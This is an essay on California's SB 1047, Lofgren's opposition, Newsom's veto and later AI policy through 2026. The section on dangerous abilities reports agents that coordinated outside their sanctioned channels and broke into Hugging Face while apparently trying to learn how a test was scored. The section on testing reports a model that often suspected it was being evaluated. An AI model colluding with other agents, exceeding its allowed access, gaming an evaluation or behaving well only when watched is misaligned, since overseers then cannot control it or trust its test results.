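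The bill now covered only harms that a model had caused or "materially enabled". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says a judge would usually ask whether the malicious actor could have done the same harm without the developer's activities. In the example above, if Firm A's version helped terrorists who could have done the same harm without the original model, the original model's developer would not be liable. If the original model had made the crucial difference, the question would still be whether its developer had taken enough care.

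Wiener also added a cost threshold, so that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would count as a developer. This changes nothing for Firm B in the example, which spent $30 million. But computing gets cheaper, and once Firm B could do the same work for $9 million, it would have no duties, and the original developer would presumably be responsible for its version again. The amendment protected companies that modify open models, but it might in time have left more of the burden on those that publish them.

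California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version sent to the governor, defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, that leaves out Firm A's $7.5 million version, which would be neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, since the section-by-section summary treats any modified version as a derivative.

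Other amendments reduced the state's role by eliminating the Frontier Model Division and moving its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a board enlarged to nine members. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury. Developers would face civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings called this limit on enforcement before harm occurs the most significant amendment and reported that Anthropic had asked for it.

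A few changes made the bill stricter. Annual audits would start in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports. The exclusion for public information now applied only to what an ordinary person could reasonably find, so it would not cover a weapon design that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers.

### The congressional letters of 15 and 19 August

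On the day Wiener announced these changes, Lofgren and seven House colleagues asked Newsom to veto the bill. The amended text did not appear in print until 19 August, so the only full version available to them was the July text she had already criticised.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to the speaker of the Assembly. The bill was due for a floor vote from 20 August and had to pass by the end of the month, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They credited Wiener for the changes but still opposed the bill, and now argued that California should defer to Congress.

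Wiener's letter of 11 August had already given the obvious reply that Congress had a poor record of passing technology laws. The final bill also included a clause under which federal law would prevail wherever the two conflicted. Federal law would have prevailed anyway, but the clause makes it harder to see how SB 1047 would have stopped Congress from acting. A better reason for leaving the matter to Congress is that companies would rather follow one national rule than several state ones, though that matters more once other states have passed their own rules.

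They also argued for controlling the physical means of making weapons. This is a serious alternative for biological and chemical weapons. Someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials and equipment, and controls on these work just as well if the instructions came from a library. But such controls do much less against two other harms that SB 1047 covered, cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer, and harm from a model acting with limited human oversight. Governments could have both controlled laboratory supplies and required tests of AI models.

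### The veto

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that selecting them only by size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

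Lofgren had not made this argument. It supports a law that covers more models or sorts them by use, whereas she wanted the legislature to set the bill aside. The argument has some force against the final text, because the $100 million floor would have excluded cheap but dangerous models until the legislature changed the law.

Newsom agreed most closely with Lofgren on the need for evidence. He wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he described federal work on guidance against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had used in her first letter. It is unclear from the overlap where he got the idea, since the eight House members and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, among others, had also lobbied him directly. He did not mention kill switches or open-weight models, which had taken up much of her letter.

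Newsom sided with Wiener on whether to wait, writing that California could not hold off until a major catastrophe occurred and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. Lofgren commended the veto the same day, although Newsom's reasons allowed for state action that she preferred to leave to Congress.

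## How the letter's claims have held up since 2024

Lofgren and Newsom both wanted any law to rest on evidence, and much more evidence has emerged since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. The evidence so far supports Wiener's view that AI models could become dangerous, at least in cybersecurity, and Lofgren's view that methods of testing for danger are poor. Her expectation that Congress would act has held up poorly.

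### Dangerous abilities and actual harm

Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. If she meant harm that had already happened, her statement still seems true, because nobody has publicly traced mass casualties to an AI model. But the evidence that models have dangerous abilities is much stronger than it was in 2024.

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because its hacking ability had increased sharply. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes "a remarkable shift" in the policy debate since then, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Outside checks matter because a developer may have reasons to exaggerate what its model can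 do. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Three months later, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The evaluation group METR investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

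The break-in resembles the autonomous conduct in SB 1047's list of critical harms, but METR reported no damage on the scale the bill required. The episode would more likely have been a reportable safety incident. The risk is now hard to call hypothetical, though how often such an attack would cause serious damage remains uncertain.

A third case came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and withheld their methods.

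Wiener's forecast about cyberattacks has held up better than Lofgren's scepticism. These cases do not settle the question Kapoor and colleagues raised about marginal risk, particularly once defenders have the same tools. They also provide no evidence about biological weapons, the subject on which Lofgren's source supported her most directly.

The everyday harms she wanted lawmakers to address have continued. At a House hearing in January 2026, Lofgren (2026) said that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced thousands of nonconsensual sexual images, including some of children. She also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged users with mental health problems to commit murder and suicide. Her 2024 letter was right that these harms were real, but they did not make the larger dangers less likely.

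### Whether anyone can test for danger

Lofgren had a stronger case when she wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. Some models now recognise that they may be taking a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) in 96 percent of cases.

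Such a test is useful only if a model behaves the same way in ordinary use. An unsafe model can pass if it behaves well because it suspects a test. The 96 percent figure makes Mythos 5.2's good results harder to interpret, though it does not show that the model behaved well for this reason. Bad results are easier to interpret, since agents that break into a real company's systems are clearly able to do so, even without a standardised benchmark. Immature tests can therefore prove a model dangerous more easily than they can prove it safe, and SB 1047 asked developers for some assurance of safety.

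The federal government was still building the institutions for this work in 2026. On 25 June the House Science Committee passed ten AI bills, listed in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from Rep. Lofgren's office. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish in law a federal centre to measure the risks of advanced AI systems. Under two others, NIST would write guidance on how companies document their models, because documentation varies so widely that customers struggle to compare models, and would build a database of AI flaws modelled on its existing one for software vulnerabilities. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) describes each bill.

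Almost two years after Lofgren called the standards and evaluations underdeveloped, her own committee was voting to create some of them. This supports her account of the science but makes her proposal to wait harder to defend, because AI models kept advancing in the meantime.

The weakness of the tests can still be a reason to hold off on legislation. If a law had required the tests of 2024, companies might have kept certifying their models with methods that newer models could detect as tests, and the public might have trusted the certificates. The bill's July text reduced this problem by letting developers choose the tests.

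The evidence can also be read as showing that testing improves when developers have to do it and show others the results. Imperfect tests have already changed at least one decision. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Nobody can say what problems the tests missed. OpenAI acted on its own standards, so the episode is better evidence for testing than for a law that requires it.

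On balance, the second reading seems stronger, as long as the law does not treat passing a test as proof of safety. Policy has been moving in roughly that direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

Even the White House, which opposes most state regulation of AI, has sought outside audits of AI companies. On 29 September 2026 it announced a voluntary accord with six companies, along with an executive order on "super intelligence" (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors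 by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The final version of SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 2026, so the companies are accepting a voluntary version of that duty about a year later. The deadline for hiring auditors comes before the January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Lofgren objected in 2024 to duties that arrived before the guidance, and this schedule repeats that problem on a small scale.

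### Open-weight models

Lofgren predicted that developers would stop publishing their models if SB 1047 held them responsible for what others did with the copies. The bill was vetoed, so nobody can test this prediction directly. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed models. American developers lost the lead in open models even though SB 1047 never became law, so there must have been other causes.

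This strengthens Lofgren's concern about competitiveness in one respect. If an American law discouraged the publication of open models today, start-ups that rely on free models could turn to Chinese ones, and California would find it hard to enforce safety duties on a developer in China with no business in the state. The law could then reduce American influence over open models without preventing powerful ones from being available.

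But the short gap also makes the danger more pressing. Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because it had kept the weights. If open models stay only months behind, an ability that leads one company to restrict its model may soon be in weights that anyone can download and that can't be recalled. The gap would also limit what any single state could achieve, since a California rule might delay an American company's release of such a model but not a foreign competitor's.

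The Grok case complicates the finding by Kapoor and colleagues that sexual deepfakes were the strongest argument against open-weight models. Grok produced its images on X's main platform at users' request, and the company could have refused those requests. One case cannot show whether open-weight or closed models cause more of this harm, but it does show that keeping control of a model does not prevent misuse if the company does not use that control.

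### SB 53 and the exodus that Lofgren feared

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, only partly tests Lofgren's warning that companies would leave California or withhold their models, because Wiener left out most of what she had objected to. The Hill's *‘We have no peers’* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047's "much more heavy-handed approach" of testing before release and liability for severe harm, and reports that SB 53 was received much better.

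| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Those whose models exceed 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Follow it and publish a redacted copy | Follow it and publish it |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release | No equivalent ban |
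| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or at once if people are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 53's maximum penalty is much lower than SB 1047's would have been. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, the maximum for a first violation would have been just over $10 million. Legislators first set SB 53's maximum at $10 million but cut it to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Developers must give the state summaries of their risk assessments for models used only inside the company, but the public does not see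 these summaries.

Critics on the other side think SB 53 is too weak. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their published plans and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Wiener has predicted that the audits he dropped could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

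SB 53 kept both provisions that Lofgren had supported in 2024. An analysis by the California Legislature describes them as a consortium to plan CalCompute and a ban on retaliation against employees who report dangers. The protection against retaliation is narrower than in SB 1047 because legislators removed contractors from it.

The best-known cases of withheld models in 2026 had nothing to do with SB 53. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026).

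Anthropic supported SB 53, so it does not seem to have seen the bill as a reason to leave California. This counts against the broad claim that regulating frontier AI drives companies out of the state, but it does not show how they would have responded to SB 1047's audits, ban on unsafe releases and much larger fines. A company might accept a duty to publish its plans but still hold back a model if it was not confident it could defend the release in court.

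The veto of SB 1047 did not free developers from lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

### Congress and the White House

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Lofgren said in a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". The administration changed four months later, and much of the federal activity that followed was an attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

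In 2025 a Republican budget bill proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. California House Democrats (2025) protested that it would block state guardrails "without any meaningful federal alternative", and the Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Rep. Matsui's office, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold those states' federal broadband money.

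The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding within 90 days on a federal reporting and disclosure standard, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Such a standard would override conflicting state laws, which could include SB 53 because it is mainly a disclosure law. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* argues that the commission has no authority to impose one on AI companies. The order's exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and government purchases of AI, reported in Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026), would not cover SB 53.

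By June 2026 the administration had become more worried about the models themselves. A new executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Anthropic was forced to withdraw its models the same month, and Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The federal government was now intervening more forcefully than California could have under SB 1047, which limited court-ordered shutdowns.

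Congress moved more slowly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. A commission of House Democrats said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and the Republican majority leader preferred to turn to another committee for AI legislation (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)). Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but that it would do more harm than good because it blocked so many state laws.

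Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Those 11 bills presumably included the ten from Lofgren's committee.

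Three serious proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in early December, and Hashim and colleagues compare them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
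- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. Wiener's 2024 doubts about Congress have so far proved justified. Still, the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals go further than SB 1047, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. If Congress passes one in 2027, Lofgren could say a national law was worth waiting for, although it would come three years after she asked California to stand aside.

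### Lofgren on state laws since 2025

Lofgren's position has shifted as Congress has failed to pass a federal law. She called Trump's December 2025 order "not lawful" and said if the president wanted to resolve conflicts between state laws, he could work with Congress on a federal standard. She complained that Republicans had been "missing in action" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025)).

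Lofgren went further at the January 2026 hearing, saying that without a federal framework "we should be encouraging states to experiment" and that Congress should not block state laws "while we twiddle our thumbs". She added that she would not defend every state law. She said some of California's were appropriate, and that Newsom, "with the support of the delegation", had vetoed bills that were not.

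This is consistent with her letter of 7 August 2024, but harder to reconcile with her later calls to leave the matter to Congress. There was no federal framework in 2024 either. She may have expected one soon, and her complaint about Republican inaction suggests she was disappointed when none came. She does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53, so it is unclear whether she would count it among the appropriate laws.

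Her legislative work has stayed closer to the letter. As she described them, the ten bills of June 2026 would fund education, set up task forces against AI fraud and improve measurement, including of data centres' energy and water use. None would make a developer test a model before releasing it. She praised the bills but complained that Republicans had struck down or barred Democratic proposals on data centres, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI. She also sponsored a Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act in June 2026, according to Votewiser's *Zoe Lofgren CA Democratic Representative*.

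Lofgren will soon have more say over what Congress does. After Democrats won the House in November 2026, she announced she would seek to chair the Science Committee and called for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026)). Her three legislative priorities are AI, quantum technology and fusion, and she expects politics to make AI the hardest, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).
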